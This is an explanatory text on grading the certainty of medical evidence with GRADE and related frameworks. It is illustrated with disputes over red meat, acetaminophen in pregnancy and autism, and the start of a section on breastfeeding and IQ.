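*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception to these starting levels. A study of more than 97,000 outpatients found 1.64 cases of intestinal bleeding and 0.85 perforations per 1,000 colonoscopies. People who have not had a colonoscopy hardly ever have either in a given month, so the study provides high-certainty evidence of harm without a comparison group.

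For risk of bias, raters classify each study as low or high risk and check how much weight each group has in the pooled estimate. If the high-risk studies have more than about 55% to 65% of the weight, raters normally pool all the studies and rate down the certainty. If the low-risk studies have at least 35% to 45%, raters compare the two groups' results. Similar results suggest that bias had little effect, so raters keep all the studies and don't rate down. If the results differ substantially, raters use only the low-risk studies and again don't rate down. In one review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the estimated reduction in hospital stay was 4.4 days in the high-risk trials and one day in the low-risk trials, and the reviewers used the one-day estimate.

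The likely direction of the bias also matters. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, clinicians knew who was taking it and would have been inclined to blame it for any symptoms. The trials still found no excess of adverse events, so this bias gave the reviewers no reason to doubt that result.

Inconsistency means unexplained variation between results. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) advises raters to look at how far apart the estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap and whether they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Results would be clearly inconsistent if a treatment halved a risk in two studies and raised it by about 20% in two others. Differences in patients or doses don't count against the evidence if the results agree. If a hypothesis the reviewers wrote down beforehand credibly explains a disagreement, they report the subgroups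 separately.

Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes antibody drugs that reduced deaths from covid-19 in trials in 2020 and 2021. Laboratory tests later showed that the antibodies neutralised new variants poorly. A World Health Organization panel treated the trials as very indirect evidence and recommended against the drugs. Small mismatches, such as a somewhat older population, usually don't justify lowering the certainty rating, because relative effects seldom vary much between groups of patients.

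Raters judge imprecision by where the confidence interval falls. They subtract one level if it crosses the chosen threshold, and usually two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, the estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more, so raters subtracted two levels. Raters are also wary of large effects in small samples, since these often shrink when researchers repeat the work.

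Publication bias arises when researchers or companies leave unwelcome results unpublished. In an analysis that Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite, the US Food and Drug Administration judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 remained unpublished and 11 were published as if positive. Raters can seldom prove that studies are missing, so they record publication bias as "undetected" or "strongly suspected". They become suspicious when all the studies are small and industry funded most of them.

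### Reasons to rate up

Raters can also raise the certainty of observational evidence, provided that they have not already lowered it. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can justify raising it by one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can justify two. Guyatt and colleagues base these cut-offs on modelling studies which found that confounding rarely produces such large effects. The E-value formula from the previous section helps show why. A confounder would need associations of about 3.4 with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away a relative risk of 2, and about 9.5 to explain away a relative risk of 5. The odds of sudden infant death are about 4.5 times as high for babies who sleep on their fronts as for those who sleep on their backs, which justifies raising the certainty by one level.

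The other reason to rate certainty up in Core GRADE is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the exposure goes with more of the outcome. Confounding can produce the same pattern. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but heavier smokers also drank more coffee, and smoking was the cause.

Schünemann and colleagues also see reason to rate certainty higher when the plausible confounding would have hidden the effect. If doctors reserve a treatment for their sickest patients and those patients still do better than others, confounding is a poor explanation for the benefit.

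Many disputed claims about everyday exposures involve relative risks well below 2. Cohort studies of such an exposure will stay at low certainty, no matter how many there are, unless they show a convincing dose-response gradient or there is confounding that works against the observed effect.

### How ROBINS-I changes the starting point

ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies of Interventions) is a tool for judging an observational study against the randomized trial it is meant to stand in for. Reviewers answer detailed questions about seven kinds of bias, including confounding. *Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study* (Sterne, Hernán and colleagues, 2024) lists the possible verdicts as low, moderate, serious or critical risk.

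Raters who use the tool start observational evidence at high certainty, because the tool already accounts for the lack of randomization. According to an abstract in the *GRADE Guidelines* series, the advantage is that trials and observational studies are rated for bias on a common scale. The final grade is usually the same, because Schünemann and colleagues expect raters to take off two levels for confounding and selection bias. They require a detailed justification from anyone who takes off fewer, and there are very few examples where doing so would be appropriate.

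*GRADE Use in Evidence Syntheses Published in High-Impact-Factor Gynecology and Obstetrics Journals* points out that mixing the two procedures can penalise a study twice for the same weakness. Reviews that use ROBINS-I differ in where they start the certainty rating. *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme*, a review of Chinese health insurance, started at high. *Use of Anticoagulation Therapy in Patients With Perioperative Atrial Fibrillation* started at low, which avoids the double penalty only if the reviewers don't then lower the rating again for confounding. ROBINS-I is also slow and easy to misuse, and Core GRADE suggests simpler tools. Morgan, Thayer and colleagues (2019) describe a version for environmental exposures, which people rarely choose as a treatment.

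### An invented example

Suppose a woman with hay fever asks whether using a certain nasal spray daily in pregnancy causes asthma in the child. Among unexposed children, 80 in 1,000 develop asthma by age seven. Three of the five cohort studies adjusted for the mother's asthma and together give a relative risk of 1.15 (1.04 to 1.27). The other two did not adjust for it and give 1.40 (1.22 to 1.61). The rater first asks how certain it is that the spray raises the risk at all.

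| Step | Judgement | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Cohort studies | Low |
| Risk of bias | The three better studies carry 66% of the weight and differ from the other two, so the rater uses only those three | Low |
| Inconsistency | Their estimates are 1.10, 1.14 and 1.21, with overlapping intervals | Low |
| Indirectness | All three studied daily use in pregnancy | Low |
| Imprecision | The interval excludes a relative risk of 1 | Low |
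| Publication bias | Large studies with public funding, and no sign of missing ones | Low |
| Large effect | 1.15 is far below 2 | Low |
| Dose-response | Heavier users' children have more asthma, but heavier users also have worse allergies | Low |

The evidence that the spray raises the risk is of low certainty. A rater using ROBINS-I would start at high certainty, take off two levels for confounding and arrive at the same grade.

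In absolute terms, a relative risk of 1.15 means 12 extra cases per 1,000 children, with an interval from 3 to 22. If the rater asks whether the increase is important and sets the threshold at 10 extra cases per 1,000, the interval crosses that threshold and the grade falls to very low.

### What a grade means

Suppose there is also a trial that assigned 600 women to the spray and 600 to a placebo. Asthma developed in 49 children in the spray group and 48 in the placebo group, a relative risk of 1.02 (0.70 to 1.50). The interval runs from 24 fewer cases per 1,000 children to 40 more. Because the estimated effect is close to zero, the rater now asks how certain it is that the spray makes little or no difference. The rater starts at high certainty and goes down two levels because the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

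The cohort studies therefore provide low certainty that the spray raises the risk, while the trial provides low certainty that it makes no important difference. Both grades are correct. The results don't conflict, because the trial's interval includes 1.15. An assistant that reported only "the certainty is low" would leave out most of what the user needs.

BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* defines low certainty to mean that the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and very low certainty to mean that it probably is. Neither definition includes a probability that an effect exists, so low certainty does not mean even odds. A rater who knew of a convincing biological mechanism might put that probability at 75% and one who knew of none at 20%, and both could accept the same grade.

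A low certainty rating also doesn't mean that a treatment has no effect. Hultcrantz and colleagues discuss trials comparing longer and shorter treatment with anti-clotting drugs after a coronary stent. Among 28,088 patients, longer treatment led to between 2 fewer and 2 more strokes per 1,000 a year, which is good evidence that any effect is trivial. The invented spray trial also found almost no difference, but it could have missed 40 extra cases per 1,000.

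Raters need judgement as well as the steps to reach a grade. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page says that ratings should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts". In one example, a treatment lowers deaths by 12%, with an interval from a 25% reduction to a 13% increase. The page leans towards taking off two levels for imprecision, but only one if raters have already taken off a level for another problem and a final grade of very low seems too harsh. This guards against absurd results, but it also means that a grade is partly an expert judgement with its reasons written down, and its quality depends on the expert.

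### How well raters agree

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the students' ratings had a reliability of 0.31 by impression and 0.66 with GRADE. The working group members' reliability rose from 0.27 to 0.72. Experts relying on intuition were no more consistent than students, which is a strong argument for using some structured method. Having pairs of raters reach consensus did not improve reliability further.

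These raters had just completed two training exercises, and many of the researchers had helped to develop GRADE. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had two reviewers independently apply GRADE to three systematic reviews. In the first review, agreement beyond chance was 0.44 for the overall grade, 0.84 for consistency and only 0.18 for precision. The two studies used different statistics, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the second study is probably closer to everyday use. Core GRADE's explicit rules for imprecision may have improved agreement on precision since then.

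Some disagreement comes from choices that the method leaves open. Guyatt and colleagues describe three review teams that classified a study as high risk only if it had at least one, two or three serious flaws, depending on the team. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and a higher one questionable. In the nasal spray example, moving the largest of the three better studies into the high-risk group could give that group most of the weight and lower the grade to very low. A one-level difference between published grades is therefore unremarkable, and an assistant that quotes a grade should name the panel that assigned it.

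### Frameworks that answer other questions

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts in prevention and primary care, gives letter grades to its recommendations. A and B mean that clinicians should offer a service, C that they should offer it selectively, and D that they should not offer it. An I means that the evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits against harms. People who read these grades as school marks will misunderstand them, because a C requires at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small, and a D can rest on excellent evidence that a test does more harm than good.

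The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, from Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans) through 2A (probably carcinogenic) and 2B (possibly carcinogenic) to 3 (not classifiable). The groups do not reflect how many cancers an agent causes or at what dose. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking is far more dangerous.

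The Burden of Proof method, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, combines the size of an effect and the strength of the evidence in a rating of one to five stars. Its researchers calculate the smallest harm that is consistent with the studies, allowing for disagreement between them, then average it over the usual range of exposure. One star means that this cautious estimate shows no harm. Two stars mean an increase in risk of up to 15%, three up to 50%, four up to 85% and five anything higher. Smoking has five stars for lung cancer. A small effect can't earn more than two stars, however strong the evidence, so two stars do not necessarily mean that the studies are poor.

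Reviewers using the Navigation Guide start human observational studies at moderate certainty rather than low. They rate animal studies separately, then combine the two ratings into a conclusion such as "known to be toxic" or "possibly toxic". The higher start suits environmental chemicals because nobody can run trials of pollutants, and regulators may need to act before the evidence is complete. But the same cohort studies could be rated "moderate" under the Navigation Guide and "low" under GRADE even when reviewers agree about their quality. This difference matters for acetaminophen, discussed in the next section.

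### Why panels disagree about red meat

Red meat shows how far apart the conclusions can end up.

| Body | Unprocessed red meat | Processed meat | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Probably carcinogenic | Carcinogenic | None, as it only classifies hazards |
| World Cancer Research Fund, 2018 | Probable cause of colorectal cancer | Convincing cause of colorectal cancer | No more than about three portions of red meat a week, and little if any processed meat |
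| NutriRECS, 2019 | Low to very low certainty of very small effects | The same | Adults can continue as they are |
| Burden of Proof, 2022 and 2025 | One or two stars, depending on the disease | Two stars for colorectal cancer and type 2 diabetes | None |

NutriRECS, an international group that writes dietary guidelines, used GRADE. Eleven of its 14 panel members voted for a weak recommendation that adults continue their current meat consumption, and three voted for a weak recommendation to cut down. The majority reasoned that the cohort studies could not rule out confounding by the other habits of people who eat a lot of meat. The largest relevant trial had tested a low-fat diet and changed meat intake only modestly, so it was indirect evidence. The estimated benefit of eating three fewer servings a week was very small, and many people who enjoy meat would not want to give it up for an uncertain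 gain. The panel did not consider animal welfare or the environment. Gordon Guyatt, who leads the Core GRADE series, co-wrote the guideline.

Critics, including prominent nutrition researchers at Harvard, replied that GRADE suits drugs better than diets. They argued that because trials can't randomly assign people to eat red meat for decades, a method that starts cohort studies at low certainty will always rate dietary evidence as weak. They pointed to consistent findings across many cohorts, supported by trials in which diet changed cholesterol and other risk factors. They also argued that a small individual risk matters when most of a population shares it.

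Some critics' objection that GRADE would have cast doubt on the harms of smoking is weak, because the relative risk of lung cancer in smokers is well above 5, which would raise the certainty rating by two levels. The wider complaint is stronger, because GRADE users will probably never rate the evidence above low certainty for an exposure with a true relative risk of 1.2.

The relative risks were not the main point of dispute. IARC's experts estimated that each 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. If 40 in every 1,000 people would otherwise develop the disease, that increase is about 7 more cases per 1,000. One person may reasonably accept that risk to keep eating bacon. A government with 50 million adults eating that much would face about 350,000 additional cases over their lifetimes, if the association is causal. NutriRECS advised individuals,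 while many of its critics were thinking about the population. An assistant can state the increase of 7 in 1,000 separately from the low certainty of the evidence, then explain why the panels' advice differs.

### Where sibling comparisons fit

None of these schemes has a separate level for sibling comparisons. *GRADEing outcomes step-by-step*, the help page for GRADE's official software, GRADEpro, lists types of non-randomized study from cohort studies to case reports but omits sibling comparisons, and the choice of type does not affect the grade anyway. A sibling comparison, which removes all confounding from factors that siblings share, therefore starts at the same level as a design that removes none of that confounding.

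A rater can treat the sibling comparisons as the low-risk studies in a larger body of evidence and apply Core GRADE's rule for risk of bias. The invented results in the previous section were 1.18 (1.05 to 1.33) for a cohort study and 1.14 (0.83 to 1.58) for a sibling comparison. In a standard pooled analysis, the sibling comparison would carry only about 12% of the weight, well below the 35% it would need to count as appreciable evidence. The cohort study would determine the estimate, and the rater would probably rate it down for bias. A very large sibling study could reach 35%, but the rater would still have to show that measurement error and differences between pregnancies had not distorted its result.

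A rater using ROBINS-I can start a sibling comparison at high certainty and argue for lowering it one level instead of two, because the design deals with the most worrying confounders. A precise sibling comparison could then be rated moderate. The argument is strongest where genes or family background are the main concern and the exposure records are good. It is weak where the mother's reason for taking a drug changed between pregnancies.

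A third option is to grade the sibling comparisons separately and show that grade beside the one for the cohorts. This takes more space, but it keeps a large cohort analysis from outweighing a small sibling analysis, and it lets readers see the disagreement. It is the best choice when the two designs produce different results.

Raters should apply Core GRADE's advice about the direction of bias whichever route they take. Random measurement error can justify rating down a sibling comparison that finds no association, but not one that finds a harm.

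## Acetaminophen in pregnancy and autism, a claim without trials

On 22 September 2025, President Donald Trump and senior US health officials linked acetaminophen use in pregnancy to autism. Trump called the drug a "big factor" (Tunnicliffe, Cumpston and colleagues, 2026, *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences*), and the announcement included advice that pregnant women should avoid it. The officials cited a review of observational studies, which are the only kind of human evidence on this claim.

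### The announcement and the official responses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, used milder language the same day. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promised that the agency would change the drug's label to warn of a possible association with autism. In its notice, the FDA acknowledged that "a causal relationship has not been established" and that some studies contradict the association.

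*Paracetamol in pregnancy: Navigating clinical uncertainty* (Ben Saad, Barki and colleagues, 2026) collected the responses of medical bodies. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the drug safe and pointed out that the two best studies had found no significant association. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine described the evidence for a causal effect as "simply inconclusive". Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists still considered the drug the safest option. The European Medicines Agency saw no new evidence that required a change to its advice, which is to use the drug when needed, at the lowest effective dose and frequency. All four supported using the drug, but the American College made a stronger claim about the evidence than the Society did, and an assistant that writes "medical societies reject the link" omits that difference.

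By January 2026 the FDA had proposed label changes, while UK and EU regulators advised no changes, according to Samara and Khalil's commentary, *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Reassurance Amidst Uncertainty*. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists still recommends acetaminophen as the first choice for fever and pain, according to the Science News article *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again*.

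The announcement seems to have discouraged pregnant women from taking acetaminophen. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn't increase risk of child's autism or ADHD* mentions two papers, in *The Lancet* and *Pediatrics*, that found fewer pregnant women took it afterwards. Avoiding the drug also has risks. Researchers have linked untreated fever to miscarriage, neural tube defects and preterm birth, and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen can harm the fetus later in pregnancy.

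### The review behind the announcement

*Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders* (Prada, Ritz and colleagues, 2025) is the review that the officials cited. It included 46 studies and used the Navigation Guide, an environmental health method that initially rates observational studies as moderate-certainty evidence. Of these studies, 27 reported a positive association, 9 reported none and 4 reported a lower risk among exposed children. The studies differed too much to pool, so the conclusion rests on the number reporting each result and on a quality score for each study. Studies with higher scores reported positive associations more often. Prada and colleagues concluded that the evidence is consistent with an association and that doctors should advise pregnant women to limit acetaminophen use.

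Only 8 of the 46 studies are about autism, and one of those is a sibling analysis counted separately from its parent study. Of the rest, 20 are about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 18 are about other aspects of development, so "27 of 46" is not a tally for autism alone. Counting significant results also gives a case-control study of 215 children the same weight as a cohort of 2.48 million.

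Tunnicliffe and colleagues list further problems. The review had no registered protocol. It averaged risk-of-bias scores across domains, so four autism studies appeared to be at low risk even though some of their domains had critical problems. The reviewers also added an "expert opinion score" without explaining how they calculated it. Prada and colleagues concede that their scale gives every domain equal weight and can make ratings look more precise than they are. They partly addressed this by repeating the analysis without the lowest-scoring studies, and again with double weight on confounding.

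The review's senior author, Andrea Baccarelli, declared in the paper that he had been an expert witness for families suing over the drug. The court later dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. His involvement is a reason to check the review carefully, but it doesn't show that the review is wrong. His position was also more moderate than the President's. In a statement reported in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using acetaminophen during pregnancy may increase children's autism and ADHD risk* (2025), he recommended caution, especially about heavy or prolonged use, and called for research to determine whether the association is causal.

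### Whole cohorts and siblings

The largest study, published in 2024 by Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues, followed 2.48 million children born in Sweden from 1995 to 2019. It reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly diagnoses accumulate in two groups and are close to relative risks when the outcome is uncommon. In the whole cohort, the ratio for autism was 1.05 (1.02 to 1.08). That corresponds to diagnoses in about 1.42% of exposed children and 1.33% of unexposed children, or 9 extra diagnoses per 10,000. Among full siblings, the ratio was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04).

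The E-value for 1.05 is about 1.28, and for the lower limit it is 1.16. Those are weak associations, and an infection or an inherited tendency to both pain and autism could plausibly be linked that strongly to both acetaminophen use and autism. Even without the sibling analysis, the Swedish cohort would be poor evidence of harm.

| Study | Children | Recorded as exposed | Autism, whole cohort | Autism, siblings |
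|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2016 | 64,322 | 56% | 1.19 (1.04 to 1.35) | Not compared |
| Sweden, 2024 | 2.48 million | 7.5% | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.08) | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| Japan, 2025 | 217,602 | 39% | Slightly raised | 0.86 (0.64 to 1.16) |
| Taiwan, 2026 | 2 million | Prescriptions only | Raised | No association overall |
| Hong Kong, 2026 | 708,020 | 43% | Slightly raised | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.11) |

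*Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment* (D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the Swedish and Japanese sibling results and obtained an odds ratio of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.03). It lists 262,852 children for this analysis, but 217,602 of them are the entire Japanese cohort, which contributes only 3% of the weight, so the pooled estimate is in effect the Swedish one. Across all studies with adjusted estimates, the odds ratio was 1.08 (0.95 to 1.22). The paper describes this as an absence of association, although the interval extends to a 22% increase in the odds.

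The Hong Kong study is more useful as a check because it comes from a different health system with very different exposure records. Luo and colleagues compared 124,333 children whose mothers had a prescription in some pregnancies but not in others. *Prenatal paracetamol exposure cleared of ASD, ADHD risk in offspring*, from MIMS, gives a sibling ratio of 1.00, which did not change materially with the trimester, cumulative dose or pattern of use. Some children were followed for only two years, which is early for an autism diagnosis.

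As a negative control, Luo and colleagues also looked at prescriptions before pregnancy, which were associated with autism and ADHD too, according to HealthDay's *Study reveals no link between prenatal acetaminophen and autism or ADHD* (2026). A tablet taken months before conception does not reach the fetus, so something about the mothers probably explains at least part of the association. The control is imperfect because women who take painkillers before pregnancy tend to take them during it as well, so a real effect of use in pregnancy could also produce a weak association with earlier prescriptions.

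The commentators are less independent than the number of papers suggests. Samara and Khalil, who wrote the January commentary, also co-authored the review by D'Antonio and colleagues. Ahlqvist, who led the Swedish study, and Brian Lee wrote the commentary on the Hong Kong study. This overlap doesn't make their conclusions wrong, but an assistant should not present them as four independent verdicts.

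### The divergent sibling results from Taiwan

A study of 2 million births in Taiwan repeated the earlier pattern, in which the association appeared in the whole cohort and disappeared among siblings. The researchers then split the sibling pairs by which child was exposed. Epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) reports a hazard ratio for autism of 1.75 (1.29 to 2.36) when only the older sibling was exposed, and 0.74 (0.57 to 0.96) when only the younger was. It is not plausible that the drug causes autism in older siblings and prevents it in younger ones.

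One explanation is that older siblings were more likely to have a diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the drug. Suppose this multiplies their rate by *b*, and the true hazard ratio for the drug is *R*. Pairs with an exposed older child will then show *R* × *b*, and pairs with an exposed younger child will show *R* / *b*. Multiplying the two results cancels *b*:

R = √(1.75 × 0.74) ≈ 1.14

The 95% interval around this figure runs from roughly 0.93 to 1.39, which is compatible with either no effect or a sizeable one. The same calculation for ADHD, where the two ratios were 1.33 and 0.75, gives 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09). A birth-order bias therefore accounts for the ADHD results, but the autism results remain unclear.

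The calculation fails if the bias differs between the two kinds of pair. It also doesn't remove carryover. If mothers avoid the drug after having an autistic child, both ratios rise, and so does their product.

Commentators drew different but compatible lessons from the study. According to the journal's summary, in Scimex's *Is there a link between paracetamol during pregnancy and autism and ADHD*, the divergence points to unaddressed bias, so the sibling design can't support firm conclusions. Gounder, in *A New Tylenol Study Doesn't Show What the Headlines May Claim*, argues that nothing has changed, because the data still don't show that the drug causes autism. The Taiwanese data give no good evidence of harm, but their null sibling result is also poor evidence of safety, since it averages two results that are both probably biased.

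### How much under-recording could hide

The researchers most concerned about possible harm have responded to the sibling studies. Ann Bauer, a co-author of the Prada review, also led a 2021 statement with Shanna Swan and others, in which 91 scientists called for precaution. Prada and colleagues object that sibling comparisons lose statistical power and may remove the part of a real effect that siblings share. The loss of power matters little in the Swedish study, where the confidence interval for the sibling comparison is narrow, and nobody has established a mechanism by which siblings would share the effect.

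Their objection to the exposure records is more serious. Swedish midwives asked pregnant women about medicines in general but didn't ask specifically about acetaminophen. The records show use in about 7.5% of pregnancies, whereas other studies find that around half of pregnant women take it.

Suppose 500 of every 1,000 pregnancies involve the drug and the records capture 75 of them. The other 425 users are counted among the 925 women recorded as unexposed, so 46% of that group took it. If the true risk ratio is 1.20, the average risk in that group is 1 + 0.46 × 0.20, or about 1.09 times the risk without the drug. The whole-cohort risk ratio would then be 1.20 / 1.09, or about 1.10, so under-recording on this scale would hide about half of the increase. By the same calculation, Sweden's observed ratio of 1.05 would correspond to a true ratio of about 1.10.

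A sibling comparison can lose more, because mothers tend to repeat their habits. Let *c* be the chance that the sibling of an exposed child was also exposed. If the records capture 15% of users at random and never list a non-user, the share of "unexposed" siblings who were in fact exposed is

q = 0.85c / (1 − 0.15c)

and a true ratio *R* appears as *R* / (1 + *q*(*R* − 1)). The last column below applies this in reverse to the upper limit of the Swedish sibling result, 1.04.

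| Chance that the sibling of an exposed child was also exposed | "Unexposed" siblings who were exposed | A true ratio of 1.20 would appear as | Largest true ratio compatible with 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 75% | 72% | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 88% | 1.02 | 1.50 |

The objection is therefore partly right. If mothers' habits are very stable, with *c* above about 80%, the Swedish sibling data cannot rule out a true ratio of 1.20. But even at 90%, a drug that doubled the risk would produce a sibling ratio of about 1.06, which is outside the Swedish interval.

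The table may also exaggerate the loss, because it is based on the assumption that the records miss users at random. A woman who told her midwife about the drug in one pregnancy was probably more willing than average to mention it in another, so a record of no use is more believable in these families. Women who took the drug often may also have been more likely to mention it. The comparison would then be between heavier users and a mix of light users and non-users, which would make an effect that grows with dose easier to see.

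The Hong Kong study provides a check, because its records list 43% of children as exposed. If half of women used the drug and *c* is 75%, about 29% of the siblings recorded as unexposed would have been exposed. The upper limit of 1.11 then corresponds to a true ratio of about 1.16, the same as Sweden's limit, even though the Hong Kong study has better records but fewer cases and less precise estimates.

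The Hong Kong records have a different weakness. They list prescriptions, so they miss tablets that women bought themselves and include tablets that women never took. The calculation does not account for this second error, which would weaken the result further.

### A meta-analysis with the wrong number in it

In May 2026, *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* reported that exposed children had 18% higher odds of an autism diagnosis (p < 0.0001). The review covered eight studies and more than 2.5 million people, and its abstract describes the association as consistent, "albeit modest". An assistant that searched for recent systematic reviews that summer could easily have opened its answer with "18% higher".

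In a September letter in the same journal, *Comments on: Prenatal acetaminophen and autism*, Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026) traced the figure to the Swedish cohort, which supplied 95.7% of the weight in the pooled estimate. The meta-analysis had entered that cohort with an odds ratio of 1.18, but the Swedish paper contains no such result for autism. Its hazard ratios are 1.05 for the whole cohort and 0.98 for siblings.

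If the weights stay the same and the other studies average about 1.18, replacing the wrong figure with 1.05 lowers the pooled estimate to about 1.06, and replacing it with 0.98 lowers it to about 0.99. The letter also found that the reviewers had combined odds ratios, hazard ratios and incidence rate ratios without converting them, and had attributed one autism estimate to a study of genital malformations in boys.

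Two clues were visible before the letter appeared. The review's results section quotes the Swedish ratios correctly, so the paper contradicts itself. The confidence interval around the 18% figure is also odd. Intervals for a ratio are normally symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate equals the square root of the product of the two limits. The review gives 1.18 with limits of 1.15 and 1.32, but √(1.15 × 1.32) is 1.23.

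Smaller errors also circulate. Ben Saad and colleagues, who argue that the drug is safe, give the Swedish sibling ratios as 0.99 for autism and 1.03 for ADHD, but the Swedish paper gives 0.98 for both. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, but their review calls the Swedish study the highest-quality evidence available. When a claim depends so heavily on one study, an assistant should take the numbers from that study and look for letters and corrections before repeating a pooled estimate.

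### A rating for ordinary use

Most of the data concern any recorded use, which is usually occasional, so the first claim to rate is about ordinary use. A reasonable threshold is 25 extra autism diagnoses per 10,000 children, though others might set it lower. From a baseline of 1.33%, that is a risk ratio of about 1.19.

Core GRADE starts these studies at low certainty, but a rater who uses ROBINS-I starts them at high and could fairly take off only one level. Siblings largely share the most worrying confounders, genes and family background. The main confounder they don't share is illness during one of the pregnancies. Fever would make the drug look harmful, so it is a poor explanation for a null result. If the drug prevents some harm by lowering a fever, that benefit could offset a toxic effect, but a pregnant woman with a fever needs to know the net result. Under-recorded use could hide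 an effect, but with *c* at 75% neither the Swedish nor the Hong Kong interval reaches the threshold. Remaining doubts about the exposure records and the unexplained divergence in Taiwan justify taking off one level.

| Claim | Certainty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use adds no more than 25 autism diagnoses per 10,000 children | Moderate | Two large sibling studies exclude more under plausible assumptions about recording |
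| Ordinary use adds none at all | Low | Increases of a few per cent would escape every study so far |
| Use for a month or more raises the risk | Very low | Few exposed children, and the reasons for long use are strong confounders |

The first rating is a judgement, and a rater who thinks mothers' habits are more stable than 75% implies should change it to low. The rating applies to the average child. A harm confined to a small, unusually vulnerable group might not show up in an average, and none of these studies was designed to detect one.

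The data rule out the announcement's implication that acetaminophen is a "big factor" in autism. If the true ratio is 1.16, the highest that the Swedish and Hong Kong sibling data allow at 75%, and half of all pregnant women take the drug, it would account for about 7% of autism diagnoses. If the sibling results are right as they stand, the share is probably close to zero.

### Heavy and prolonged use

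Much of the remaining concern is about women who take the drug for weeks. In the Danish cohort, use for more than 20 weeks was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.89 (1.19 to 3.02) for autism with hyperactive symptoms. Use was not associated with autism without such symptoms, which suggests that the finding may have more to do with ADHD.

A study from Boston measured acetaminophen and its by-products in umbilical cord blood. The odds of an autism diagnosis were 3.62 times as high for children in the top third of measurements as for those in the bottom third (confidence interval 1.62 to 8.60). A blood measurement doesn't rely on the mother's memory, but the body clears acetaminophen within about a day, so cord blood mostly reflects what she took around the time of labour rather than in the preceding months. The study also had only 996 children.

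Evidence from siblings is limited, and commentators have read it differently. An early Norwegian study of 2,919 sibling pairs linked 28 or more days of use to poorer motor and communication skills and more behaviour problems, but it did not examine autism diagnoses. Samara and Khalil write that a later, larger Norwegian study found the same pattern for ADHD. That study, Gustavson, Ystrom and colleagues' *Acetaminophen use during pregnancy and offspring attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* (2021), found about twice the risk of ADHD after 29 or more days of use when it compared children across families, but within families the hazard ratio was 1.06 (interval 0.51 to 2.05). Siblings without long exposure also had a raised risk, which points towards family factors, but the within-family interval is wide enough to include a doubling of risk.

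The Hong Kong study found no association with persistent use or with higher cumulative doses, which is the best reassurance so far. But it relied on prescriptions to measure what women took. Researchers also have to separate the drug's effects from those of whatever made a woman need a painkiller for a month, such as migraine, arthritis or a long infection. It would help to compare women who have the same condition but treat it differently, and to record how many tablets they take each week.

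Regulators and researchers disagree less about how to use acetaminophen in pregnancy than about its effects. European regulators and the Hong Kong researchers recommend the lowest effective dose, and the Hong Kong researchers add that it should be taken for the shortest necessary time. Prada and colleagues recommend judicious use and accept that the alternatives have worse safety records. Under any of these recommendations, a pregnant woman with a high fever has good reason to treat it. If she has needed the drug every day for weeks, she has a reason to see her doctor, because the evidence is weakest for such prolonged use and because the cause of her pain needs to be found.

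## Breastfeeding and hormone therapy, two claims with trials

Researchers have run large trials on two other disputed claims: that breastfeeding makes children more intelligent, and that hormone therapy after menopause prevents heart disease. Each trial tested a narrower question than the one people usually ask.

### Breastfeeding in cohorts and between siblings

Breastfed children tend to do better on intelligence tests. *Breastfeeding during infancy and neurocognitive function in adolescence* (Yang, Martin and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 17 observational studies that found an average advantage of 3.4 IQ points (2.3 to 4.6). The advantage was 4.1 points up to age nine and 1.9 points between ages 10 and 19. IQ scales have a standard deviation of 15, so 3.4 points would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

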